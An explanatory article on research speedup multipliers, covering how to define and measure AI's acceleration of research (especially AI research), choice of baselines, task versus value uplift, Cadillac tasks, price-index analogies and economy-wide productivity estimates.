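# Research speedup multipliers as a measure of how far AI has automated science

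## What a research speedup multiplier measures

A research speedup multiplier is the factor by which research advances faster with artificial intelligence (AI) than it would without it. A multiplier of 2x means research moves twice as fast, and one below 1x means AI slows it down. People use the term mostly for research on AI itself, since the companies that build AI systems also use them to develop the next ones, but it can also apply to fields such as chemistry or mathematics.

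An older approach treats the automation of AI research as a milestone. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* cites earlier surveys and interviews in which experts predicted whether AI would be able to automate AI research this century, or when it would. A date for that milestone doesn't capture earlier speedups, and AI may well double the pace of research long before it does all of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario AI 2027, describe a stage at which AI systems do the coding, human scientists still direct the research, and progress runs about five times as fast. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation comes in degrees, from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* counts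 any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation. By that definition, AI research is already partly automated, and only the size of the effect is in question.

The milestone also doesn't determine how fast progress will be once AI reaches it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish automatability from automation. Research is automatable when AI could make technical improvements as well as human researchers do, at the same cost, but slow adoption or regulation could still keep humans in the job. They add that even full automation might not make progress accelerate indefinitely, if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

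Forecasters want a number, rather than a yes or no, for how much AI speeds up AI research. The better AI that results may speed up research further, and whether this loop fizzles out or builds depends on how much each improvement adds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats metrics of AI's contribution to AI research as the most direct evidence on this question, but warns that more automation may simply be what it takes to keep progress at its present pace. For governments, the problem is planning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the possibility of decades of progress in a few years, and experts do not agree on how likely this is. Managers inside companies need to know whether human review still keeps up with the work that AI produces.

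Safety policies also need a measure of degree, because a company has to decide in advance at what point stricter safeguards begin. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* contrasts OpenAI's 5x threshold with a 2x threshold at Anthropic.

### The definition by equivalence

Kokotajlo and Lifland define their version of the multiplier through an equivalence. Imagine the same AI project twice. In one version the staff use AI to speed up their research, and in the other they do not. Now ask how many weeks the project without AI would need to match one week of the project with it. If five weeks without AI yield what one week with AI yields, the multiplier is 5x:

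multiplier = time without AI / time with AI, for the same progress

Neither project may expand its computing power by much, so that AI gets no credit for new chips.

A research speedup multiplier compares the pace of research with AI to the pace it would have had in the same week without AI, which is called the counterfactual baseline. Comparing this year with last year can mislead, because the pace of research also changes for other reasons. Suppose a field has used up its easy ideas and would have slowed to half its former pace without AI. With a 2x multiplier, it continues at its former pace, and an observer who looks only at the record of discoveries sees no effect of AI. Conversely, a laboratory that doubles its staff will speed up with or without AI, so the same observer could credit AI with a speedup that came from hiring.

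The definition holds the amount of progress equal, so hours of work matter only for the progress they produce. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but doesn't help carry them out. They argue that even if carrying out experiments took half of the researchers' time, the multiplier could exceed 2x, because researchers would learn more from each experiment.

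The equivalence is less reliable for large multipliers. If AI systems make discoveries that unaided humans would never have made, no number of weeks without AI matches one week with it, and the multiplier is formally infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not sure how to handle this. They also have to reduce differences between research agendas to a single dimension, since a project with AI might pursue different questions altogether. Both problems are minor for small multipliers, where AI mostly produces the same results sooner.

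### From time to speed

Many measurements are changes in time ("the task took 25% less time"), while multipliers compare speeds. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the multiplier. If a task takes 25% less time, the new time is 0.75 of the old one, so the multiplier is 1 / 0.75 = 1.33x. If it takes 25% more time, the multiplier is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8x.

| Change in time with AI | Speed factor |
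| --- | --- |
| 25% more | 0.8x |
| none | 1x |
| 25% less | 1.33x |
| 50% less | 2x |
| 80% less | 5x |
| 90% less | 10x |

Speed does not rise evenly with time saved. Going from 80% to 90% of time saved doubles the speed, from 5x to 10x. In everyday language, "25% faster" can mean either a speed of 1.25x, which saves 20% of the time, or a time saving of 25%, which is a speed of 1.33x.

A speed factor for some tasks also does not convert directly into one for a whole working day. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an AI agent, at 4x, and four hours in meetings, at 1x. The coding is worth sixteen hours of unaided work and the meetings four, so the eight-hour day produces twenty hours' worth of work and the researcher's factor is 20 / 8 = 2.5x. If the half-and-half split instead describes the day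 before AI arrived, the same work now takes one hour of coding and four of meetings, and the factor is 8 / 5 = 1.6x. Both calculations use 4x for coding, but they differ in whether the researcher has since moved hours into coding.

### Task, researcher, laboratory, science

People quote multipliers for one task, one researcher, one laboratory or a whole science. The same AI system can have very different multipliers at each level.

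In a hypothetical battery-materials laboratory, writing a script to analyse test data took ten hours without AI and takes one hour with it, a 10x speedup on that task. Without AI, each researcher spent sixteen hours of a forty-hour week on such scripts and twenty-four on reading, planning and bench work, which AI does not speed up. With AI, the sixteen hours shrink to 1.6, so the same week's work takes 25.6 hours and the researcher's overall speedup is 40 / 25.6, or about 1.56x.

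A typical project at this laboratory takes 25 weeks. Researchers work for 16 of those and spend the other nine waiting for test cells to charge and discharge hundreds of times. At their new speed, the researchers finish their work in 10.2 weeks, but the cell tests still take nine. The project now lasts 19.2 weeks, so the laboratory's speedup is 25 / 19.2, or about 1.3x. A researcher who reports being "ten times faster" and a director who reports "thirty percent faster" could both be right.

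The multiplier for a whole field is calculated differently, because laboratories work in parallel and their output adds up. If half of all battery research comes from laboratories like this one and half from laboratories that do not use AI, the field moves at the average of 1.3x and 1x, which is 1.15x. The field's speedup would be smaller if the faster laboratories only reached the same results as one another a little sooner. In *Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, Jones (2025) asks how much AI can accelerate different research fields.

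The example simplifies how a real laboratory works. It assumes that the steps of a project happen one after another, though a real researcher might start a second project while the cells run. It also assumes that everyone keeps the same mix of work as before and that every hour saved is equally valuable. The last assumption is doubtful enough that METR (2026), in a survey of AI users, asked about speed and value separately. It defined speed as the raw difference in how long tasks take, and value as what the respondent's team or leadership would find valuable.

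Kwa (2026) distinguishes coding uplift (the gain in speed on software engineering alone) from researcher uplift (the gain in one researcher's total useful output) and from the speedup of a company's research overall. In his estimates each is smaller than the one before, since coding is only part of the job and research also needs computing power. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* uses a measure that falls between researcher uplift and the company-wide speedup. By this definition, AI accelerates research labour by 3x if it is as useful to the company as having its employees work three times faster. The author roughly guesses that this would make AI progress overall only about 1.6x as fast. He still prefers to describe an AI system's capability by the labour figure, as in "3x AIs" and "10x AIs", because the overall figure also depends on how scarce computing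 power is, which people disagree about for reasons unrelated to the AI.

A speedup multiplier can mislead readers unless the writer specifies whether it measures researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, once described a threshold in its safety policy as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and the company revised the text to make clear that it meant the pace. The battery laboratory would pass a 1.5x threshold for productivity but miss a 1.5x threshold for the pace of progress.

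### Software progress and effective compute

The usual measure of progress in AI research starts from computing power, or "compute". AI systems improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because of software progress, meaning better algorithms and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply their multiplier only to software progress because a better algorithm can go into the next training run almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale.

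One can express software progress as a saving in compute. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers need half as much training compute as last year to get the same score on a fixed test, efficiency has doubled.

Effective compute is the amount of computing power used to train a model, adjusted upward for better algorithms. METR explains it by asking how much more compute a team would have needed to match a newer model using the algorithms available when the older one was trained. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed only half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown 4x. It is hard to say when two very different models have the same performance, so METR fell back on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models'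 relative economic value.

Because these gains multiply, a speedup multiplier applies to the exponent of growth. Suppose, with invented figures, that software efficiency triples every year without AI. A 2x multiplier fits two years of this progress into one, so efficiency grows ninefold a year (3 × 3), not sixfold. Suppose also that the compute used in training triples every year, with or without AI. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year without AI (3 from hardware × 3 from software) and 27-fold with it (3 from hardware × 9 from software). That is three triplings a year instead of two, so the 2x multiplier on software progress gives a 1.5x multiplier on AI progress as a whole.

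### Randomized trials and confidence intervals

No one can work through the same week both with and without AI, so the closest substitute is a randomized trial, which randomly decides which people may use AI, or on which tasks. The people or tasks without AI form the control group. Because random assignment doesn't depend on skill or difficulty, the two groups should differ on average only in their use of AI, and the ratio of their working times estimates the speed factor. Without random assignment, people would use AI where they expected it to help, and a comparison would mix the effect of the tool with the effect of their choice. Chan and colleagues propose trials of this sort for AI research, in which teams of humans, teams of AI systems and mixed teams work on the same tasks.

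Chance still affects the result, especially in small trials, where a few unusually hard tasks can land in one group. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval with the estimate. If a trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals calculated from it would contain the true value. A common way to compute an interval is bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly draws random samples from the existing data, recalculates the result for each, and keeps the range that holds the middle 95% of results. METR (2026) used bootstrapping to compute error bars for its estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete. If a trial yields 1.2x with an interval from 0.9x to 1.6x, its data are compatible with anything from a mild slowdown to a large gain. An interval accounts only for chance, so a poor comparison can still make the whole range too high or too low.

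Controlled trials suit tasks that take hours or days. A laboratory or a whole science has no closely matched counterpart to serve as a control group, so multipliers at those levels rely on an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without AI.

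## Choosing the baseline without AI

An estimate of how fast a laboratory would have progressed without AI depends on what "without AI" means. The laboratory might lose every AI tool or only the newest ones, and it might have a year to hire and retrain staff or no warning at all. Each version gives a different multiplier for the same laboratory, and people who quote multipliers often don't specify which version they mean.

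### Which AI to remove

The broadest baseline removes all AI. This is hard to imagine because search engines, spam filters and translation tools have used machine learning for years. A narrower baseline removes only language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding tools. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic is narrower still, covering only the gain from coding agents. It would exclude, for example, the help a researcher gets from a chatbot in reading many papers.

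Other authors choose a cut-off date. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude AI from after 2024, while *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* excludes all AI that was not public by January 2023. The date matters most when the multiplier is small. Suppose the tools of 2024 already made research 1.1x as fast as no AI at all. A multiplier of 5x over those tools is then 5.5x over no AI, and that difference would be smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. But 1.2x over those tools is 1.32x over no AI, which raises the gain from 20% to 32%.

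A fixed date also keeps AI help out of the human baseline. *A breakdown* defines an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. If the comparison were with experts of some future year, they would have AI help of their own. In the extreme case, an expert would hand everything over to the AI, and the AI would be compared with itself.

A multiplier measures total uplift if the baseline is no AI, and incremental uplift if the baseline is earlier AI, such as last year's. Total uplift is the product of the successive incremental uplifts, as long as nothing else about the comparison changes. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median guess that AI makes coding 2x as fast and that the gain above 1x doubles every five months. At that rate, the speedup would have been 1.5x five months earlier, so the incremental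 uplift over those five months would be 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33x. The same situation could be reported as a 2x or a 1.33x speedup, depending on the baseline.

Companies that develop AI face a further problem because they study AI and also use it to train new models. A commenter on *A breakdown* pointed out that developers of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in steps) use other AI systems to generate training data and grade answers. Without those systems the whole method might fail, so even a fairly weak AI could count as more than doubling the value of the company's labour. The author replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do. The commenter then worried that this narrower definition would miss an AI that was mediocre at employees' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training environments that progress sped up dramatically. One suggestion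 in the discussion was to add a second criterion, that AI progress as a whole runs more than 1.5x as fast.

### What to hold fixed

A laboratory that gives up AI can spend the savings on more staff. In *A breakdown*, the company can spend as much on running AI as it pays in salaries. Suppose such a laboratory moves 2x as fast as the same staff would without AI. If spending the AI money on doubling its staff would instead make it 1.4x as fast, the multiplier at equal budgets is 2 / 1.4, or about 1.43x. An economist asking whether AI is worth its price would want this lower figure.

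Computing power matters at least as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold it almost constant. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much faster software progress would run once AI does all the research, and it lets compute keep growing at a constant exponential rate. This growth helps an automated laboratory in a way it cannot help a fixed number of people, because more chips can run more AI researchers.

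Historical baselines leave even more factors uncontrolled. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) compares future progress with the pace of 2018 to 2024 and counts gains from larger compute budgets as well as from better algorithms. A company could therefore raise its multiplier by buying more chips.

Another approach is to hold compute fixed and remove people instead of AI. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same cumulative compute as today's laboratories but fewer researchers and less working time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a laboratory with many fast automated researchers to make much more. This avoids having to choose which AI to remove, but it assumes that adding labour has a similar effect on progress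 to removing it. Returns could well flatten as labour grows, in which case the slow company would lose more than the automated laboratory gains.

### Time to readapt

Suppose an AI company suddenly lost its AI tools. Programmers who had spent two years directing AI agents would have to write code by hand again, in a codebase that AI largely wrote, for projects they chose because AI made them feasible. Over the following months, they would regain their old skills, and the company would drop some projects and hire more programmers. The multiplier is largest if the baseline is the first week without AI, and it shrinks if the baseline is a later period, when people have had more time to adjust.

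People without AI would adjust partly by choosing different work. METR points out that the tasks people do with AI can include some they would never have attempted without it. Timing those tasks without AI gives a very large speed factor, but a person without AI would have spent the time on something else.

People also need time to get used to having AI. *A breakdown* allows about six months for staff to integrate a new system into their work. Comparing a practised team without AI to a team in its first week with a new tool would make the tool look worse than it is.

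### One laboratory, three multipliers

A hypothetical laboratory takes ten weeks to improve a training algorithm with its current AI, spending four weeks on coding and six on experiments and analysis. The table shows how long the same improvement would take under three baselines.

| Baseline | Coding | Experiments and analysis | Relearning and replanning | Total | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
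| Last year's AI | 9 weeks | 6 weeks | none | 15 weeks | 1.5x |
| No AI, after a year to readapt | 14 weeks | 6 weeks | none | 20 weeks | 2x |
| No AI from tomorrow | 18 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 30 weeks | 3x |

A manager deciding whether this year's upgrade was worth the money needs the 1.5x figure. Someone who wants to know how much AI contributes to the pace of research should use the 2x, because it allows for how a laboratory would reorganise if it had to work without AI for long. The 3x mostly measures how much the laboratory depends on its tools, which is useful when planning for an outage. If the laboratory announces that AI makes it "three times as fast" without giving the baseline, most readers will take 3x to be AI's contribution to the pace of research.

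### The AI 2027 baseline

Kokotajlo and Lifland make more of these choices explicit than most forecasters do. Their definition compares a leading AI project with a version of it that may not use AI to speed up algorithmic progress. Yet they count the second version's time as "N weeks with no post-2024 AIs", which would allow the AI tools of 2024 and earlier. This mismatch hardly matters for the large multipliers in their forecast, but anyone who applies the definition to today's tools has to choose between the two baselines.

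An appendix to the forecast clarifies that the project without AI may still use AI in a "static role", for example to generate training data or as the subject of an experiment, but not to choose, design or carry out experiments, or to improve the training process. Some exception of this kind is necessary because a project can't study AI without using any. If an AI writes a million practice problems according to a recipe that people designed, both projects may use it, so it adds nothing to the multiplier. If the AI also improves the recipe, that part counts. The line is hard to draw in practice because one system could easily do both in an afternoon.

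Kokotajlo and Lifland also clarify that the human workforce in the baseline is the same for every company. It is the staff that OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in AI 2027, would have if hiring followed past trends and nobody automated research. They do this because a company could otherwise raise its multiplier by firing people. Suppose a company makes ten units of progress a month with AI, and its 1,000 researchers would make two without it, a multiplier of 5x. The company then dismisses 800 researchers whose work AI has taken over and still makes ten units. The remaining 200 would make only one unit without AI, so the multiplier rises to 10x even though the AI is no better. With the projected workforce, the multiplier stays at 5x.

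The drawback is that the multiplier no longer describes any actual company. A start-up with fifty employees would get a multiplier based on the projected staff of OpenBrain, so the number describes the start-up's AI rather than the start-up itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this makes the multiplier less relevant to particular situations, and call this baseline the "least bad solution" they have found.

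They treat compute similarly, because AI systems make better use of large amounts of it than people do. A delivery of new chips would therefore raise the multiplier too. They let each project add only around 1% more computing power, enough to try out improved algorithms, and concede that this limit may be too strict. New recruits in the project without AI get time to settle in, but the appendix does not specify whether existing staff who have come to rely on AI get time to relearn their jobs. In the hypothetical laboratory above, that time made the difference between 2x and 3x.

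### Multiplier and observed acceleration

Kokotajlo and Lifland also leave out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, so their multiplier differs from the acceleration an observer would see in the record of a laboratory's progress.

Suppose the first doubling of an algorithm's efficiency takes 100 researcher-years of work and the second takes 200. A laboratory with 100 researchers and no AI would need one year for the first doubling and two for the second. If AI arrives after the first doubling and makes research 2x as fast, the second doubling also takes one year. The rate of progress stays at one doubling a year, even though the multiplier is 2x.

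If the multiplier stays at 2x, the third doubling takes two years. An observer now sees progress slowing down, while AI helps exactly as much as before. To keep up one doubling a year, the multiplier would have to rise to 4x. In general:

observed acceleration = multiplier × (pace without AI now / pace before AI)

For the second doubling, AI multiplies the pace by 2 while the unaided pace would have halved, so the observed pace stays flat (2 × 0.5 = 1). The record shows only the observed pace, so nobody can work out the multiplier without estimating how much the unaided pace would have changed. If it would have fallen by only a tenth instead of half, the same flat trend implies a multiplier of about 1.1x.

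Comparing a laboratory that has AI with a twin that never had it could mislead. In the third year of the example, the twin is finishing its second doubling, at a pace of half a doubling a year. The laboratory with AI is already on its third doubling, which is twice as hard, and also moves at half a doubling a year. The two therefore look equally fast. The multiplier of 2x appears only if both start from the same state of knowledge, which is why the AI 2027 definition needs a project that gives up AI now rather than one that never had it.

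Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues report in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that their earlier timelines model inadvertently assumed a lasting 2x multiplier would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. Correcting this mistake and lowering their estimates of how much AI helps in the early stages made their median date for a superhuman coder about two years later. How steeply returns diminish is also one of the two assumptions that matter most in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), where steeper diminishing returns delay almost complete automation more than nearly any other change.

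Hiring and chip purchases can also speed up AI progress, so a visible acceleration doesn't necessarily mean that AI is driving its own progress. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only when AI systems are enough to make progress speed up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. A constant 2x multiplier doesn't meet this condition, because it raises the pace only once.

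### When nobody works without AI

The easiest baseline is the recent past, when humans did the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* notes that natural ways of estimating the speedup from full automation often use this comparison. But that period is further away each year, and current progress can no longer be used as a substitute for it. The AI Futures Project used to treat today's rate of progress as if humans had achieved it alone, but has dropped this approximation as "increasingly false". A model that treats AI's present contribution as human work and then adds a speedup from AI counts part of the effect twice, so it predicts automation too early.

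Experiments could supply a fresh baseline, but only if people agree to work without AI. METR (2026) found developers increasingly unwilling to do so, even for pay. Researchers have several substitutes for such experiments, each with its own bias.

Comparing a newer model with an older one is the easiest option for participants, who still have some AI. But it measures only the speedup the newer model adds. To estimate the speedup over no AI, researchers would have to multiply a chain of such comparisons, which compounds the errors. If five comparisons are each 10% too high, the total is 61% too high. Companies also withdraw old models, which makes a missing comparison hard to run later.

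Comparing a holdout team, which works without AI, with colleagues who use it measures total uplift directly. Chan and colleagues warn that in the team trials they propose, skilled participants are expensive, the gap between teams depends on how expert the humans are, and results from different years are hard to compare because the people differ. Inside a company, there is also leakage, because the holdout team would use software and experimental results that other teams produced with AI. Its measured pace would then be faster than its true pace without AI. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. Participants could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but those who most dislike working without AI would be even less likely to sign up, and the trial would need more people to detect an effect of the same size.

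Staff can tolerate short periods without AI more easily, and METR suggests brief, intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay. But a week is too short for most research projects. It also comes close to the overnight baseline, because people are out of practice at working without AI and are partway through work planned around it, which exaggerates the multiplier. Staff may put off the tasks where AI helps most until the week is over, which understates the multiplier. There is no good reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

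METR also lists fixed tasks as an option. The experimenters choose these tasks so that participants can't withhold the ones that suit AI, but the tasks may not resemble the participants' real work. The remaining option is to ask people how long their work would have taken without AI. METR is hopeful about carefully worded questionnaires but considers the answers hard to interpret. This will probably get harder as more researchers enter the field without ever having done the job without AI.

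## Why time saved on tasks differs from value gained

Even if people could say exactly how long their work would have taken without AI, the hours saved wouldn't show how much more their work is worth. This is because of task substitution, where people change how they divide their time once AI makes some tasks faster.

In a May 2026 note, METR separates three measures of uplift. "Old tasks" are what a person would do on a typical day before AI. "New tasks" are what the same person chooses to do once AI is available, including tasks that don't use it.

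old-task uplift = time for the old tasks without AI / time for the old tasks with AI

new-task uplift = time for the new tasks without AI / time for the new tasks with AI

value uplift = value of a day with AI / value of a day without AI

Under some simplifying assumptions, old-task uplift is at most value uplift, and value uplift is at most new-task uplift.

### Documents and pull requests

METR illustrates the ordering with a software engineer who spends eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer completes four of each. AI then makes writing pull requests twice as fast but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of task, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

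The old tasks took eight hours without AI and now take six with it, so their uplift is 8 / 6, or +33%. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it, so their uplift is 12 / 8, or +50%.

To calculate value uplift, one needs a rule for what the work is worth. The example uses this one:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

Under this rule, each extra pull request adds less value than the last unless the engineer also writes more documents. The old day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new day is worth √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, so the value uplift is 5.66 / 4 ≈ 1.41, or +41%.

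Value uplift can't be below 33%, because the engineer could use the two saved hours to do a third more of everything. That would produce 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 5.33. An engineer who chooses well would pick a different mix only if it were worth at least as much, and this one preferred four documents and eight pull requests, worth 5.66.

Without AI, the new day's tasks would take twelve hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do only two thirds of each kind, worth about 3.77. The engineer could have chosen that mix before AI but chose four of each, worth 4. The old day was therefore worth at least two thirds as much as the new one, so the upper limit on the increase in value is 50%.

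Value uplift falls between these limits, depending on how well one kind of work substitutes for the other. If each pull request were useless without a document to go with it, the engineer would do 5.33 of each a day, and all three measures would be +33%. If a pull request were always worth as much as a document, the engineer would write only pull requests, sixteen a day, and both value uplift and new-task uplift would be +100%.

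The more AI changes how long tasks take relative to each other, the further apart the limits are. In METR's second case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. Under the same value rule, the engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to four of each. With AI, the original day's tasks take 4.8 hours instead of eight. Without AI, the new day's tasks would have taken 24 hours. Value rises from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 to 4.

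| Speed of pull requests with AI | Old-task uplift | Value uplift | New-task uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5x | +67% | +124% | +200% |

### The link to price indices

Economists met the same problem when measuring inflation. A Laspeyres price index compares the cost of last year's shopping basket at old and new prices, and a Paasche index does the same for this year's basket. In *The Problem of the True Index of the Cost of Living*, first published in 1924, Konus (1939) related both to a "true" index, which compares the lowest cost of reaching the same standard of living at old and new prices. Diewert (2021) explains in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* that the Laspeyres index is generally higher than the true one because people buy more of whatever has become cheaper, and that the Paasche index is generally lower.

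If hours replace prices, old-task uplift is 1 divided by the Laspeyres index and new-task uplift is 1 divided by the Paasche index. In the first case above, the Laspeyres index is 6 / 8 = 0.75, the Paasche index is 8 / 12 = 0.67 and the true index is 0.71. The three uplifts are the reciprocals of these indexes, so the largest index gives the smallest uplift.

Diewert also suggests taking the geometric mean of the two observable indices (the square root of their product), which should be close to the true index if the two are not too far apart. For the engineer this gives √(1.33 × 1.5) = 1.41 and √(1.67 × 3) = 2.24. These match value uplift exactly, but only because the method is exact for the square-root value rule. A company that timed both its old and its new tasks could estimate value uplift this way without knowing its value rule, but it would have less reason to trust the estimate if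 the limits were as far apart as +67% and +200%.

### Cadillac tasks

New-task uplift is least informative when AI makes it practical to do something that people hardly did before. METR calls work a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it faster, and its value is much lower than the time saving suggests. The image comes from a draft by Cunningham (2026), *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, which compares AI to a technology that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than one that makes all cars cheaper.

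Cunningham gives the example of using ChatGPT for five minutes a day to do literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours by hand, a speedup of roughly 100x. Counting the time saved, he now does sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day. But he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews, so the value of his output has not doubled.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), METR's mathematical companion to the note, shows how large the error can get. If a curve shows how many times a person would do a task depending on how long it takes, the value of a speedup is the area under the curve between the new time and the old one. Old-task uplift replaces this area with a rectangle whose height is the number of times the person did the task before the speedup, and new-task uplift uses the number after it. People almost never did a Cadillac task before the speedup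 but do it often afterward, so new-task uplift can overstate its value by any factor.

In an invented example, an app takes 100 hours to build by hand and one hour with AI, and someone who built none before now builds five. Timing the new tasks gives a saving of 5 × 99 = 495 hours. If this person would not have built any app that took more than three hours, the gain is at most 5 × 2 = 10 hours. One of the two authors reports a similar change: he began to build personal apps only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt, and earlier, smaller reductions in the work required had not been enough. The authors treat the fact that he built essentially none before as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the work they took.

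Kwa reports the same pattern in code at METR, where people now make things they wouldn't write by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete rework of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He also points out that such code has a minimum value if people choose sensibly how to spend their time. If AI makes a task 25x as fast, an hour with AI replaces 25 hours by hand. People would spend that hour only if the result were worth at least an hour of other work, so the code is worth at least 1/25, or 0.04, of ordinary code that takes as long to write by hand.

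Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times more productive while economic growth remains modest. The explanation is plausible, but slow adoption and inaccurate self-reports would produce the same gap, and their model offers no way to tell these causes apart.

Many measurements of AI's effect are close to new-task uplift, because researchers can most easily observe what people do now. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides estimated time without AI by estimated time with it for the tasks people gave to the agents. Survey answers about speed can be inflated in the same way, which is one reason METR also asked about value.

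### When the ordering fails

The proof assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. METR acknowledges that mistakes about either could reverse the ordering. Suppose AI doubles the engineer's speed on pull requests, but the engineer wrongly believes it also speeds up documents and so writes six documents and four pull requests a day. These tasks take eight hours with AI and would take ten without it, so new-task uplift is +25%, below the old-task uplift of +33%. Value uplift is lower than both, at about +22%.

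People may also choose tasks for reasons other than immediate output. An engineer might spend weeks using AI on work it still does badly to learn how to use it, and a measurement during those weeks would miss the later benefit. Kwa adds convenience, company policy and fun as reasons, and thinks people may spend more time writing code now that it is often more enjoyable. METR notes that it is very hard to incentivise people to maximise their productivity.

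Analysts also have no standard way to divide work into tasks. If AI leads the engineer to add thorough tests to every pull request, one analyst might count the tests as a new task, and another might count the pull request with its tests as the same task done better. They would then time different sets of tasks and report different uplifts for the same day's work.

The proof also holds only if value doubles when a person does twice as much of everything. This condition fails when a team can use only a limited number of documents and pull requests. Value uplift then has no single size, because the extra hours needed without AI depend on whether the aim is to match the old day's value or the new day's.

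### From conversations to the whole economy

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, used time savings on single tasks to estimate a gain for the whole US economy. They had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, review 100,000 of its conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional alone and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that AI reduced the time by 80% on average, a 5x speedup. They then matched the conversations to O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and weighted each task by its share of working time and wages. They assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample.

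By one estimate, the AI of 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if the whole economy adopted it over ten years. METR restates the calculation as a single step. Claude helps with about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and each takes 80% less time, so the total gain is 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%.

The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem. In a competitive economy without distortions, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. If tasks that make up 11% of work become 1% faster, output rises by about 0.11%. A 5x speedup equals about 162 successive gains of 1%. If the share stays at 11% throughout, the small gains add up to 0.11 × ln 5.

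The theorem holds only for small changes, so applying it to a 5x speedup requires an assumption about how that share changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended the theorem to larger changes. The result then depends on elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. A constant share corresponds to an elasticity of 1, in which case people do five times as much of the faster tasks in the same number of hours. If they did only their old tasks, the gain would be 1 / (0.89 + 0.11 / 5), or about 10%, so much of the 17% depends on the extra work being valuable.

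Cunningham calculates the gain in output from a 5x speedup on tasks that take 10% of a person's time. The result depends heavily on whether the 10% describes the person's time before AI or after.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share after AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no substitution) | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
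| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

At an elasticity of 2, people shift time towards the tasks that AI speeds up, so if these tasks take 10% of the day after AI, they took only about 2% before. Most of the work an observer sees on these tasks is then work that people previously didn't think was worth the time.

In a January 2026 follow-up, Anthropic varied the elasticity of substitution between the tasks within each occupation. The estimate of 1.8 points a year fell to 0.7–0.9 at an elasticity of 0.5 and rose to 2.2–2.6 at 1.5. Accounting for tasks at which Claude fails lowered the original estimate to 1.0–1.2. The follow-up also reproduced the 1.8 estimate from a sample ten times as large, but this is weak confirmation because the researchers chose the cut-off for rare tasks to make the results match. With almost no cut-off, the estimate was about 5 points a year.

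The 80% saving is also uncertain. Tamkin and McCrory checked Claude's time estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded times and found a rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But the conversations don't show how long people spent checking or correcting the output afterwards. Earlier randomized trials also mostly found smaller savings, ranging from 56% to a net loss of time. With a saving of 40% instead of 80%, the one-step calculation would give under 6%.

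METR thinks the 17% would probably be too high even if every time estimate were correct, because each O*NET task is a group of many smaller tasks, and people can substitute within the group. For example, one group contains invoices, reports, memos and letters. The O*NET weights describe work before AI, which might otherwise suggest that the 17% is too low.

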